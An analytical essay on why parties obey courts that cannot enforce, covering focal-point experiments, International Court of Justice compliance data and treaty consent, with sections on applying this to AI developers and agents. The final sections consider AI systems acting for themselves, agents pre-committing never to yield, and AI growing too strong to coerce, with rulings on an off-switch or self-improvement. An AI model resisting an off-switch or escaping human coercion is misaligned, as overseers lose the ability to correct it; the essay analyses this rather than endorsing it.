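Suppose both firms agree that the brand name belongs to whichever of them used it first, but each is 70 per cent sure that it was first. Both may then insist on using the name. A judge whose findings of fact are right nine times in ten finds for Harrow. By Bayes' rule, Castell's confidence should fall from 70 to about 21 per cent. If Castell had started out 99 per cent sure, it would still be about 92 per cent sure. Even unpersuaded, it might yield, because Harrow now has a public finding in its favour and will probably insist on its right to the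 name.

Accurate findings also discourage people from starting disputes. A firm with no right to the name gets nothing if it makes no claim. If a coin toss decides the dispute, a baseless claim has an even chance of winning 4, so it is worth 2. With a judge who is right nine times in ten, the claim is worth only 0.4, and a modest filing fee would deter it. *The Expressive Power of Adjudication* identifies a trade-off between resolving disputes and avoiding them. Using a coin toss is one form of this trade-off, because it settles disputes cheaply but encourages more of them.

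### Laboratory tests

In real disputes, the focal effect of a ruling is hard to separate from fear of punishment or respect for the court. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, therefore began with an experiment that did not mention law. They recruited 103 students, eight of whom served as leaders, and had the rest play about nine rounds of hawk-dove for money, each against a new opponent. If one player insisted and the other yielded, the first earned $2 and the second earned nothing. If both yielded, each earned $1, and if both insisted, each lost $1.

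Some groups received no message. In others, before each round, a spinner pointed to one of the two equilibria, or a leader wrote one on the blackboard. The researchers chose some leaders at random and others by quiz score. They told all the players they were free to ignore the message.

| Source of the message | Choices that matched the message |
|---|---|
| No message | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader chosen at random | 74% |
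| Leader chosen by quiz | 76% |

The figure for groups without a message shows how often players made the same choice by chance. The spinner had no authority or judgement but raised the rate by 14 percentage points. Quiz-chosen leaders had significantly more influence than the spinner, but the experiment did not detect a difference between the two kinds of leader. Players also came to regard the message as a standard of fairness. They resented an opponent who insisted when told to yield much more than one who yielded when told to insist. Players still went against even the most effective messages in about a quarter of their choices, so a court relying on this effect alone would not prevent every clash.

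*Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler, 2008) reports an experiment on the effect of law itself, in which 361 people imagined a dispute over a cat. The participant had adopted the cat, a thief had stolen it, and a second person had bought it in good faith. In the hawk-dove version, if both claimants insisted on keeping the cat, it would go to a distant shelter that might kill it. In the prisoner's dilemma version, it would go to a responsible owner far away, which was good enough that insisting was always the better choice. Some participants learned that the law favoured the other claimant, but that neither the police nor the courts would act.

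As the theory predicts, learning this reduced the share who insisted more in hawk-dove (from 44 to 27 per cent) than in the prisoner's dilemma (from 66 to 64 per cent). However, the law's effect did not differ significantly between the two games (p = 0.12). A second experiment, in which 92 law students negotiated an imaginary contract, did find a significant difference. When the two sides preferred different terms but both wanted a contract, a default rule favouring the other side reduced insistence from 72 to 42 per cent. When participants preferred no contract to the other side's terms, insistence fell only from 90 to 78 per cent, which could have been chance.

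In the cat experiment, the law also had almost no effect on participants who said they had chosen what they thought was deserved. They mostly insisted even when the cat might die. A party that cares more about being in the right than about the outcome may not respond to a change in expectations.

A judge who always favours the same side loses influence too. McAdams describes an experiment in which pairs could coordinate on a split of 7 and 3, 5 and 5, or 3 and 7. When an arbiter recommended the same unequal split in all six games, more than half of the players ignored the advice and kept to the equal split. When the arbiter alternated between the two unequal splits, all the players eventually followed the recommendations. Alternation gave each side an average of 5, the same as the equal split. Players were therefore willing to accept the smaller share in some games when the arbiter gave them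 the larger share in others.

### When a ruling changes nothing

Scholars still disagree about how much law can achieve without coercion. *Law, Coercion, and Expression* (Rasmusen, 2015) reviews two books on the question, one by McAdams and a more sceptical one by Frederick Schauer. The focal point theory itself implies several limits.

A ruling cannot create a focal point when only one outcome is an equilibrium. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, changing what Castell expects of Harrow achieves nothing, because Castell breaks the data agreement either way. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but the parties still have to agree on what counts as cooperating. McAdams and Nadler give the example of people who fish the same bay and may disagree about whether to protect the stock by limiting licences, catches or fishing days. Two AI developers who promise to test their systems before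 release could disagree about which tests are adequate. A judge who defines an adequate test lets both developers see when one of them has cheated, but they will comply only if the threat of losing future cooperation is strong enough.

The loser may also prefer a fight. Suppose the loser's loss from a clash is L and the other numbers in the brand-name game stay the same. The loser will then yield only if it thinks the probability that the winner will insist is above 2/(2 + L).

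| Cost of a clash to the loser (L) | Probability above which the loser yields |
|---|---|
| 18 | 10% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 0 or less | It always has reason to insist |

A powerful party may be near the bottom of this table. If it would gain from a clash, it insists on its claim whatever the judge decides, and a weaker opponent who knows this gives way. The outcome is then the same whichever side the ruling favours. The theory therefore applies best to parties that can seriously hurt each other, such as two nuclear powers. A party can also pretend that it would not mind a clash, and its opponent may be unable to tell.

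Finally, rulings can conflict. If one court awards the brand name to Harrow and another awards it to Castell, each firm may expect the other to back down. Both then insist and lose 4, when they would have earned 4/3 on average without a ruling. Even a single court can cause confusion by changing its position. *The defocalizing effect of international courts* (Yildiz and Yüksel, 2024) studies how neighbouring states divide the continental shelf, the seabed off their coasts. One obvious rule is equidistance, which draws the boundary equally far from both coasts. The International Court of Justice took different views over the years on whether this was the default. Because later judgments did not explicitly overturn earlier ones, governments could choose whichever suited their claim. Using data on the methods states said they preferred, Yildiz and Yüksel found that equidistance became less popular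 after key rulings and that states' positions became more varied. They consider other causes unlikely to be the main explanation, but say their findings give only some support to their expectations.

### Focal points for AI agents

AI agents can use a ruling in this way only if they predict one another's behaviour and act on the prediction. They do not need to respect the court or have a sense of justice. But Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* shows that ideas of justice can guide even selfish parties by making one equilibrium focal. An agent that does not care about fairness still has reason to yield if it expects its opponent to insist on a fair claim.

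Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, much of it written by people, so the same outcomes may stand out to them as to people and other models. How far this happens is an empirical question, as Schelling argued it is for people. The flower experiment can measure it. The share of agents from different developers that match when they answer freely shows how similar their habits are. Any increase when they know they will be rewarded for matching shows how well they reason about their partners. The same comparison works for an agent paired with a person.

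A good score on that test would not guarantee success in hawk-dove. Two copies of one model might name the same flower because they reason alike, but if they always choose alike, one cannot insist while the other yields. A ruling gives them different roles. It could be even more useful to agents with little in common, because they would not need to share the same associations. They would only need to interpret the ruling the same way and expect each other to follow it.

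Publishing rulings in a form that every agent can read would help with this, but Harrow's agent must also have reason to think that Castell's agent has read the ruling and expects Harrow's to have read it too. A tribunal could require both agents to acknowledge each ruling to the other.

Rulings are harder to make effective when agents can commit themselves in advance. Suppose Castell's agent can prove, before Harrow's agent chooses, that its instructions never allow it to yield. Harrow's agent then does better to give way, even if the judge has ruled for Harrow. If both agents adopt such instructions before either sees the other's, they will clash whatever the judge rules. A tribunal would therefore need the principals to agree, before any dispute arises, that their agents will remain free to yield.

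## How often states obey rulings that nobody can enforce

In theory, a loser may obey a judge who cannot use force, either to protect its future dealings or because it expects the winner to stand firm. States have taken disputes to such judges for more than a century, so we can check how often losers obey in practice. The International Court of Justice has the best-documented record. In the UN Charter, every member promises to comply with the Court's decisions in cases to which it is a party. If a loser breaks this promise, the winner can ask the Security Council for help. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang point out in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (2025) that the Council has never enforced a judgment, probably in large part because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

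### Final judgments

In a count published in 1987, the lawyer Jonathan Charney found only four cases of noncompliance with final judgments of the International Court of Justice. States more often refused to take part. In ten of 28 cases that reached a significant stage between 1947 and 1987, a state stayed away from at least some of the proceedings. Paulson (2004), in *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987*, reports these figures and follows 14 later judgments. Paulson estimates that states fully complied with 80 per cent of decisions from 1946 to 1987 and 60 per cent from 1987 to 2004.

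Paulson counted a state as complying if it accepted the judgment as final and carried out its obligations reasonably and in good faith. Paulson also assumed compliance where information was scarce and nobody had complained in public, but a winner may stay silent because it has given up. The sample has only 14 cases, so three delays or refusals are enough to explain the whole fall from 80 to 60 per cent.

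Other scholars who studied the same period were more positive. Constanze Schulte, whose 2004 book Garay and colleagues quote, found only four open refusals. Albania would not compensate Britain for warships damaged by mines, Iceland kept foreign trawlers out of waters it claimed, Iran refused to release American diplomats, and the United States rejected a judgment won by Nicaragua. Schulte adds that in each case the state later complied in part, or changes in law or politics made the judgment matter less. Jones (2012), in *Why Comply?*, found no case of open and lasting defiance after the Nicaragua judgment. In 2014 Joan Donoghue, then one of the Court's judges, put the compliance rate at perhaps three quarters, "depending on how one categorizes various situations".

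The compliance rate in a more recent count, Webb's *Patience and Perseverance*, depends heavily on how judgments are classified. Webb looks at 20 final judgments from roughly the decade to 2024 and finds full compliance with five, partial compliance with four and none with four. Another five required nothing of anyone, and two are unclassified. Of the 13 classified judgments that a state could have disobeyed, states fully complied with 38 per cent and at least partly complied with 69 per cent. But some of Webb's labels could change with time. Webb counts Uganda as fully compliant because it had paid the first of five yearly instalments of $65 million to the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Webb counts as noncompliance a case in which the Court had told the United States and Iran to agree on compensation, and nobody had reported any talks seven months later.

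States comply more often in disputes over territory, rivers and the sea. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* covers 29 rulings by the Court and its predecessor. It lists 25 that states carried out, three that they carried out after an appeal, and one that they did not carry out. Webb also looked at 15 final rulings by other tribunals under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and states appear to have complied with all but one, usually quickly. Webb suggests that these disputes are often technical and concern a single issue, such as where a boundary runs or whether a state must release a ship.

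### Interim orders

A case at the Court can take years, so the judges can issue *provisional measures*, temporary orders that protect the parties' rights until the final judgment. States obey these much less often than final judgments. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) puts compliance at about 50 per cent since 2001. Garay and colleagues cite a similar figure from 2023, and *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* repeats it and reports that the rate is falling. These estimates may not be independent.

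| Rulings | Source | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Final judgments, 1946–1987 | Paulson | 80% full |
| Final judgments, 1987–2004 | Paulson | 60% full |
| 13 recent final judgments that required action | Webb | 38% full, 69% full or partial |
| 15 law of the sea rulings | Webb | 93% |
| Interim orders since 2001 | Völkerrechtsblog | About 50% |

In the *LaGrand* case in 2001, the Court settled that these interim orders are binding. It had told the United States to take all measures at its disposal to stop the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, while the case continued, but Arizona executed him anyway. The ruling made interim orders more attractive to request. *The LaGrand effect* (Saengkrai and Yüksel, 2026) found that states had requested them in two of the Court's first 40 cases, but in 60 of 164 by March 2024.

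States obey interim orders less often than final judgments partly because of what the orders demand. An interim order may require a state to halt an offensive already under way, before the Court has decided whether the attack was illegal or even whether it has jurisdiction. A final judgment on a boundary often comes long after the fighting has ended.

### Trade rulings and investor awards

Rulings from some other international tribunals are easier to enforce. *A New Generation of International Adjudication* (Born, 2012) argues that foreign investors and trading partners can now obtain rulings that are effectively enforceable against states. An investor who wins an award can often ask national courts to seize the losing state's commercial property. A state that wins at the World Trade Organization can get permission to raise tariffs on the loser, although since 2019 the loser has been able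 to stall a ruling by appealing it, because the appeals body has no judges.

Born finds that tribunals whose rulings can be enforced receive about a hundred times as many filings a year as traditional international courts. States were signing nearly 50 treaties a year that provided for enforceable adjudication, and fewer than one a year that sent disputes to the International Court of Justice. These figures measure use rather than compliance. Even a high rate of payment would be weak evidence about unenforced rulings, because a state that refuses to pay an investor may lose a building or a bank account. Trade rulings are a closer comparison because the winning state has to impose the penalty itself. A small country's tariffs may barely hurt a large one, and they raise prices for the small country's own consumers.

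Born's figures suggest that states will accept strong adjudication in commercial matters when they would lose trade or investment by refusing it. AI developers might accept it for the same reason in disputes over data, contracts or computing power.

### The United States and Nicaragua

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting the contras, rebels trying to overthrow the Nicaraguan government, and for mining Nicaraguan harbours. When the Court decided it had jurisdiction, the United States stopped taking part in the case, and later withdrew its general consent to the Court's jurisdiction. The judges continued without it. In June 1986 they held that the United States had broken international law by training, arming and financing the contras and by laying the mines. They ordered it to stop and to pay reparations, in an amount to be decided later.

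In October 1986 the United States enacted a further $100 million in aid to the contras and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment. The General Assembly called for compliance by 94 votes to 3 but could not compel it. Congress ended military aid in 1988, after the public learned that officials had secretly funded the contras with money from arms sales to Iran. The scandal and a regional peace plan explain that decision better than the judgment does. In 1990 Nicaraguans elected a government friendlier to Washington, and the new government dropped the case the following year, though the United States never paid compensation.

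The refusal was embarrassing, but the Court and other states went on dealing with the United States, unlike the traders in the law merchant model, who stop dealing with a defaulter. Less than eight months after the judgment, the United States sued Italy at the Court over the treatment of an American-owned company, and Italy appeared.

The case may have changed the Court's behavior more than that of the United States. Webb reports legal scholar Aloysius Llamzon's suggestion that compliance improved after 1986 partly because the judges became more careful about accepting jurisdiction. If so, the better record had a drawback, because the Court heard fewer disputes in which a powerful party was likely to resist its ruling.

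### China and the Philippines

In 2012 China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 200 kilometres from the Philippines. The Philippines responded by starting arbitration under the Convention on the Law of the Sea, but China refused to take part. In July 2016 the arbitrators held that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. They also found that China had violated Philippine rights to fish and explore for oil. They did not decide who owned the shoal, but they found that China had unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen away from it.

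China called the award "null and void" and kept the artificial islands it had built. The Philippines did not press the matter at first because its new president, Rodrigo Duterte, wanted better relations with Beijing. He later dismissed the award as a piece of paper. After Duterte visited China in October 2016, Chinese ships let Filipino fishermen return to the waters around the shoal. This was part of what the award required, but China offered it as a favour it could take back.

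The next Philippine government relied on the award again. In 2023 its coastguard cut through a 300-metre floating barrier that China had placed near the shoal. The same year, the Philippines gave American forces access to four more bases. China's conduct at sea probably contributed to that decision, but we cannot tell how much the award influenced it. In September 2025 China announced a nature reserve at the shoal, which implied that it still considered the shoal its own.

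China has therefore suffered somewhat for its policy, but perhaps little for defying the arbitrators. The award has still been useful to the Philippines and its allies, because they can cite the same legal position when they object to Chinese patrols. It has not become a focal point for the two sides, since China has never behaved as if it expected to give way.

### Two governments that gave up land

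Nigeria gave up territory under a Court ruling. In 2002 the judges awarded the Bakassi Peninsula to Cameroon and ordered Nigeria to withdraw its soldiers, police and administrators "expeditiously and without condition". Nigeria had controlled the peninsula, and most of its residents were Nigerian. The Nigerian government at first refused to comply.

The UN Secretary-General's office then spent about four years mediating. A joint commission planned the withdrawal, marked the land border and considered what would happen to the people affected. In 2006 the two presidents signed an agreement and Nigeria pulled out its troops. The Court had also ruled in Nigeria's favour on the sea boundary and on much of the land border further north. Jones argues that states find compromise judgments easier to carry out, and this one gave Nigeria's leaders some gains to show their voters.

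Libya complied faster in its dispute with Chad over the Aouzou Strip, a border area of 114,000 square kilometres that the two countries had fought over. The Court gave the whole strip to Chad in February 1994. Libya first rejected the verdict and reportedly sent more troops, but it had withdrawn them under UN observation by the end of May. Sources that Paulson cites attribute Libya's compliance to debt and falling oil prices, which had made the war hard to afford, and to two earlier judgments on sea boundaries that had gone fairly well for Libya. Libya's experience with those judgments resembles that of the laboratory players who followed an arbiter's unequal recommendations once each side got its turn to benefit.

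Neither case was an unqualified success. Reports later placed Libyan nationals and Libyan-backed rebels in the strip. Early studies listed Nigeria among the less compliant states because they were published before it withdrew. The Nigerian case counts as a failure in 2004 and a success by the end of 2006, which is one reason to distrust compliance rates calculated soon after the rulings.

### Recent orders against states at war

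Much of the Court's recent trouble getting states to comply has come in cases under the Genocide Convention, which lets its members take disputes to the Court. In 2020 the judges ordered Myanmar to do everything in its power to prevent acts of genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Myanmar's government issued directives to its officials, but attacks on the Rohingya continued. In March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, and a Kremlin spokesperson replied that Russia had not consented to the case. In 2024 the Court issued three orders against Israel over the war in Gaza, the last concerning its offensive in Rafah. Garay and colleagues conclude that Israel did not comply, while Israel maintains that its operations were lawful.

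The order that Russia suspend its invasion is probably no longer binding. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End*, it arguably lapsed when the Court later ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the legality of the invasion itself, because the Genocide Convention did not cover it. A separate order not to make the dispute worse probably still applies. A state that ignores an interim order for long enough may therefore see it lapse.

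In December 2025 the Court changed its rules on monitoring. *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026) explains that, from 2 February 2026, the public can read the previously confidential reports that states file on how they have carried out interim orders. Völkerrechtsblog found that every state ordered to file a report did so, though only about half obeyed the interim orders. This count excludes Russia, because the Court did not ask it for a report in 2022.

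Publication should make it easier for other governments to see who has disobeyed, much as the law merchant's register did for traders, but they would still need a reason to act. Garay and colleagues argue that states owe compliance to the whole international community, so any state could lawfully respond to a refusal by, for example, suspending its own obligations to the offender. That would allow more states to punish a refusal, but it would not make them willing to punish a major power.

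### Why losers obey

*Reciprocity* means that a state obeys because it wants its opponent to obey next time. This fits the border cases well, because neighbours have to keep dealing with each other and both benefit from knowing where the border is. Ginsburg and McAdams found that states comply most often in cases that require coordination, which also fits this explanation. Nicaragua, which never received its reparations from the United States, paid Costa Rica about $379,000 in 2018 for environmental damage in their border area. Nicaragua uses the Court often and needs other states to comply when they lose to it.

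Reciprocity is weak when the winner has nothing to withhold. Nicaragua could not threaten to ignore a judgment that the United States cared about. The Gambia sued Myanmar, and South Africa sued Israel, but neither could do much to pressure the state it sued. Garay and colleagues note that weaker states are increasingly turning to the Court and often lack the means to press the losers to comply. Russia was already at war with Ukraine, so it had little cooperation left to lose.

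A good reputation can bring a state better treatment from others, but the evidence suggests that many governments will make only small sacrifices for one. They file reports and sometimes settle modest claims. Russia refused to appear when the Netherlands challenged its seizure of a Greenpeace ship, and the arbitrators ordered Russia to pay €5.4 million. Two years later the countries announced a settlement. Stopping a war is a much larger sacrifice. Reputation also depends on others noticing what a state does. Paulson suspected that Libya might have felt more pressure to stay out of the Aouzou Strip if the world had watched its withdrawal more closely.

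*Domestic politics* can help or hinder compliance. Alter (2013) argues in *The New Terrain of International Law* that international courts gain influence through "compliance constituencies", the groups inside and outside a country who want it to respect the law. India's Supreme Court carried out an award by ending the prosecution of two Italian marines. By contrast, Texas executed José Medellín, one of the Mexican citizens on death row whose cases a judgment required state courts to review. President George W. Bush had told state courts to follow the judgment, but the US Supreme Court did not treat such judgments as directly enforceable federal law.

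The International Court of Justice held in 2012 that Italian courts must not hear claims against Germany over Nazi war crimes, but Italy's Constitutional Court ruled in 2014 that complying would deny victims access to justice. The Italian government tried to satisfy both courts by creating a compensation fund in 2022. Webb observes that governments usually respond to a judgment faster than their courts do, and that the courts can later undo the government's response.

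Democracy made no obvious difference to whether states obeyed the 29 rulings on territory, rivers and the sea. The only refusal was in a dispute between two democracies. Pairs of democracies complied without an appeal in 13 of 15 cases, and pairs of non-democracies did so in 7 of 9, a difference too small to mean much.

A state might also obey because it accepts the Court's *legitimacy* and believes it ought to follow the ruling. But states obey interim orders far less often than final judgments, even though the same judges issue both and both are binding, which suggests that legitimacy is not the main reason. Respect for the Court may still be decisive when a state gives up little by obeying. Paulson found that states willing to appear before the Court were more likely to comply, but they may have been willing because they respected the judges or simply because they could accept losing the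 dispute.

States' motives varied from case to case. Losing states mostly obeyed when they needed a settled relationship with the winner and could bear the loss, and when outsiders helped them carry out the ruling. Governments refused more often when they saw the ruling as a threat to their security or control and the winner could do little about it.

### Why the rate misleads

The Court can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented, in advance or for that case. Only 74 states accept its jurisdiction over legal disputes in general. *Facing a Blow to Sovereignty* (2018) reports the legal scholar Yuval Shany's objection that compliance rates may look good because states bring only cases that are easy to resolve. Alter raises the same problem for courts that depend on consent.

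A court's compliance rate can fall even as it settles more disputes. Suppose 100 disputes arise, the parties submit 20 to a court, and the losers obey 15 of the rulings. The compliance rate is 75 per cent, but the court has settled only 15 of the 100 disputes. If the court then gains power to hear 60 of them and losers obey 30 of its rulings, compliance falls to 50 per cent but the number of disputes settled doubles. A similar change in the mix of cases could partly explain the drop in Paulson's figures. It probably does partly explain the recent fall in compliance with interim orders, because states have brought more disputes about wars.

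Compliance also doesn't show what the losing state would have done without the ruling. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, calls a law effective if it changes a state's behaviour, and a state can comply without changing anything. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often promise little more than they would have done anyway. Meyer gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels. Russia's emissions had already collapsed along with the Soviet economy, so it met its target without needing a climate policy.

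Court rulings have the same problem. In 2011 the Court held that Greece had broken an agreement by objecting to Macedonia's admission to NATO. Webb counts Greece as complying in 2019, when it became the first country to ratify Macedonia's membership. By then Macedonia had agreed to change its name to North Macedonia, which had been Greece's main demand. The ruling may have helped, but the name change is enough to explain why Greece ratified.

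Meyer mainly argues that compliance rates can also make law look weaker than it is. A state may fall short of a rule and still behave much better than it would have without one. Suppose a judge orders an AI developer to run ten safety tests, and it runs seven when it would otherwise have run two. This would count as non-compliance under a strict measure, even though the ruling led to five extra tests. A government that favours reform may even join a treaty knowing that its state will break it, so that its successors face pressure from abroad.

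Courts can also affect disputes that never reach a judgment. Finland sued Denmark in 1991 over a planned bridge across the Great Belt, a strait that Finnish shipyards used. The two governments settled after an interim decision, so there was no final judgment to count. In the example above, suppose ten of the 15 losers who obeyed would have done the same without a ruling. The court then changed the result of only five disputes. If the parties also settled 30 of the 80 other disputes because they could predict how the court would rule, the total rises to 35. The compliance rate is 75 per cent in both cases.

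### What carries over to AI

An AI developer has several of the same motives as states to obey rulings. It deals repeatedly with suppliers, customers and other developers, and can lose their business if it defies a ruling. It also has compliance constituencies, such as employees, investors and regulators, who may want it to accept a ruling even when its executives do not. A national court can also force a developer to pay, unless the developer's government shields it.

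Developers are less permanent than neighbouring states. Nigeria and Cameroon will share a border for as long as both exist, so each has reason to value a settled relationship. A developer that expects to leave its rivals behind within a year or two, or to go bankrupt, has much less reason to care how they will treat it afterwards, so its δ in the law merchant condition is lower.

An AI system acting for itself would share even fewer of these motives. It might value its future dealings, but it would have no voters, opposition parties or courts of its own to press it to obey, unless its designers built in some substitute. People might train it to respect a court's rulings, a more direct route to legitimacy than any available with states. They would then need evidence that it would still respect a ruling that seriously harmed its interests, and the record of states gives little reason to assume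 that it would.

States have also had years to comply, which AI disputes may not allow. Nigeria took four years to leave Bakassi, and Greece took more than seven to drop its objection. Albania did not settle Britain's claim from the 1940s until the 1990s. Late compliance is still very valuable in a dispute over territory, because the land remains. But if a judge orders a developer to stop training a dangerous system, complying after the training has finished may be worth nothing.

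A court for AI would face the same selection effect. Developers and AI systems would probably start by submitting disputes they could accept losing, so the court could report excellent compliance for years. That record would not show whether a party would obey an order to give up a decisive advantage, which is more like the Court ordering an army to stop.

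## Why a powerful party would submit to a court, and when it would leave

A party gives up very little by submitting only the disputes it could lose without much harm. It is harder to explain why a government or developer strong enough to defy a judge would agree to let others take it to court over future disputes. Many states have agreed to this, but most have limited their consent, and some have later withdrawn it.

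### How states consent

*Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) describes four ways a state can consent to a case at the International Court of Justice. Two states can agree to send an existing dispute to the Court. One state can file a case and the other can accept it afterwards. A treaty can provide that disputes about its own terms go to the Court. Under the Optional Clause, a state can also declare that it accepts cases from any other state that has made the same declaration. Iceland did so in February 2026, bringing the number of accepting states to 75 (Karsu, 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*). Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them.

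Most declarations contain *reservations*, which exclude certain disputes or opponents. Penny found substantive ones in 58 of 74 declarations. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* shows, for example, that Australia excludes disputes over sea boundaries and Barbados excludes disputes with other Commonwealth countries. A defendant can also rely on the reservations in the plaintiff's declaration.

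A state can add a reservation just before it does something that others may challenge. In May 1994 Canada excluded disputes over its policing of fishing in part of the north-west Atlantic from the Court's jurisdiction. Two days later a controversial fisheries law came into force, and the next year Canadian officials boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas and forced it into port. Spain sued, but the Court held that it had no jurisdiction because of the reservation. The judges accepted that states sometimes make reservations because they feel "vulnerable about the legality of their position or policy".

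In 2023, Iran accepted the Optional Clause and sued Canada the next day. Two months later, Canada narrowed its consent again. It now requires six months' written notice of any case, but it can still change or end its declaration immediately. This lets it find out who plans to sue and why, and withdraw its consent before the case begins. Penny concludes that Canada now appears to control whether anyone can sue it under the Optional Clause. Britain has had the same two terms since 2017.

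### The American withdrawal

The United States accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946 and promised six months' notice before ending its acceptance. On 6 April 1984 it announced that it would no longer accept cases about Central America, with immediate effect. Nicaragua sued three days later. The United States argued that Nicaragua's declaration had no notice period, so Nicaragua could have left at once and the United States should have the same right. The Court rejected this argument, holding that reciprocity applies to the disputes a state accepts and not to how it ends its acceptance (International Court of Justice, 1984). The six-month promise was binding, and a withdrawal that took effect after Nicaragua had filed could not stop the case.

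The United States gave proper notice on 7 October 1985, and its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction ended on 7 April 1986, less than three months before the Court ruled for Nicaragua. The notice clause had kept the case before the Court, but it could not ensure that the United States would obey the judgment. Israel's acceptance had no such clause, and Israel ended it in November 1985 with immediate effect.

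When the United States withdrew its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction, the State Department complained that fewer than a third of states had accepted it. Other states had also sued the United States three times under the Optional Clause, the Department said, while the United States had never been able to use the clause against anyone. Ende (1986), in *Reaccepting the Compulsory Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, suggests that the main reason for withdrawing was probably the administration's belief that the Court's membership was hostile to American interests.

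*The United States Should Accept, by a New Declaration, the General Compulsory Jurisdiction of the World Court* (D'Amato, 1986) disputes the claim that the United States could not sue other states there. The United States had considered suing several times but feared that defendants would turn one of its own reservations against it. The reservation protected the United States as a defendant by letting it decide for itself which disputes were domestic and therefore outside the Court's reach, but it made the United States a much weaker plaintiff because any state it sued could claim the same right. Bulgaria had done this when the United States sued it over an airliner shot down in 1955.

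The United States kept some ties with the Court. In 1988 it still belonged to about 60 treaties that sent disputes there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Support for World Court*. That year the United States also proposed that it and the Soviet Union let the Court settle a list of specific disputes and agree in advance to accept its rulings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Rebuffing World Court, U.S. Calls on Moscow to Accept Rulings*. The United States continued to oppose any role for the Court in matters of national security or the use of force. An AI developer might similarly accept a judge for data and contracts but not for decisions about which systems to train.

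### What a strong party gains and gives up

Others have good reason to doubt a party that can break its promises with little consequence, so they will charge it more. Suppose a large developer wants Harrow's freight records, which cost Harrow 6 to supply. Harrow will accept 6 if it is sure of payment, but it needs 10 to break even if it thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the developer will pay. A developer that means to pay could therefore save 4 by submitting to a judge. But Harrow will lower its price only if it believes the developer would lose more by defying the judge than the 6 it would save by not paying.

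States gain the same kind of credibility from a treaty clause that sends disputes to a court, yet most treaties do not have one. Guzman (2001), in *The Cost of Credibility*, attributes this to the kind of penalty states face for a breach. In a national court, the loser pays damages to the winner. When a court finds that a state broke a treaty, the state mainly loses the trust of others, and nobody gains what it loses. A clause therefore discourages breaches but increases the parties' combined loss from each breach that still happens.

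Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that one of two developers will breach their agreement, and that a breach would destroy 50 units of value in total. The expected loss is 10. If a clause added a public finding of the breach, the offender would lose a further 30 through lost trust.

| Arrangement | Chance of breach | Joint cost of a breach | Expected joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 20% | 50 | 10 |
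| Clause that deters well | 10% | 80 | 8 |
| Clause that deters poorly | 16% | 80 | 12.8 |
| Clause that deters poorly, with the 30 paid to the victim | 16% | 50 | 8 |

The clause is worth having if it prevents enough breaches, or if the offender pays money to the victim instead of just losing trust. Guzman also expects states to accept such clauses more readily when the stakes are low and each side is about equally likely to break the agreement. Neither condition favours a court for powerful AI developers, because their most important disputes would have very high stakes, and a developer that expects to be the usual defendant will want something in return for agreeing to a judge.

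Submitting can also work as insurance. A developer that leads today may trail in two years and would then want protection from whoever has overtaken it. D'Amato similarly argues that losing a few cases gracefully would give the United States the moral right to expect other states to obey when they lose. But a judge protects a former leader only if the new leader obeys. In *After Victory*, the political scientist John Ikenberry argues that the winners of major wars have used international institutions to make their promises of restraint credible. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises much of that account but doubts that "binding institutions" such as NATO and the World Trade Organization can do what Ikenberry claims.

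In return, a strong party gives up some of its bargaining power. A binding clause doesn't stop states from negotiating, so Guzman rejects the common argument that they avoid courts because they prefer to negotiate. Between 35 and 40 per cent of cases filed at the World Trade Organization settled before a panel heard them. But the clause changes the terms of a settlement, because the side that broke the rules can no longer simply hold out. By contrast, Penny observes that Canada, which can prevent a lawsuit, can negotiate without worrying about how a judge would view its legal arguments, and may have less reason to compromise.

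D'Amato proposed a compromise for disputes about ongoing fighting, the kind that had led the United States to leave. It would let the Court declare each side's rights and duties but not issue orders. A powerful developer might be more willing to accept a judge on those terms, and the judge's finding could still matter if customers or other developers acted on it.

### How a shift of power undoes the bargain

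All these gains depend on the strong party still wanting the cooperation of others later. If it is growing stronger, the others may not want to wait to find out whether it will.

Suppose two sides will divide $100 now and $300 later, and a war costs each of them $20. Today each side has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner would take both sums, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 400 − 20 = $180 to each. If they wait, one side will grow stronger and have an 80% chance of winning. The weaker side could then expect only 0.2 × 300 − 20 = $40 from fighting, so the stronger side would not have to offer it more than $40. Even if the weaker side gets all of today's $100, waiting brings it only $140, so it attacks now.

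Both sides would do better than by fighting if the weaker side took $100 now and $100 later, leaving the rising side with $200. But the rising side will later be strong enough to demand $260 of the $300. A court could save the deal if defying it would cost the rising side more than the extra $60. The rising side would also benefit from such a court, because without one it faces a war worth $180 to it instead of a peace worth $200.

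Goldstein thinks AI systems and humans could face this problem because the systems' abilities will keep growing. Sudden jumps would be especially dangerous, because when power shifts gradually, rational parties may be able to keep adjusting their bargain. Some rulings would also shift power. If a judge orders an AI system to accept an off-switch, humans can coerce it more easily in every later dispute. If the judge lets the system improve itself, it may become too strong to coerce. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power.

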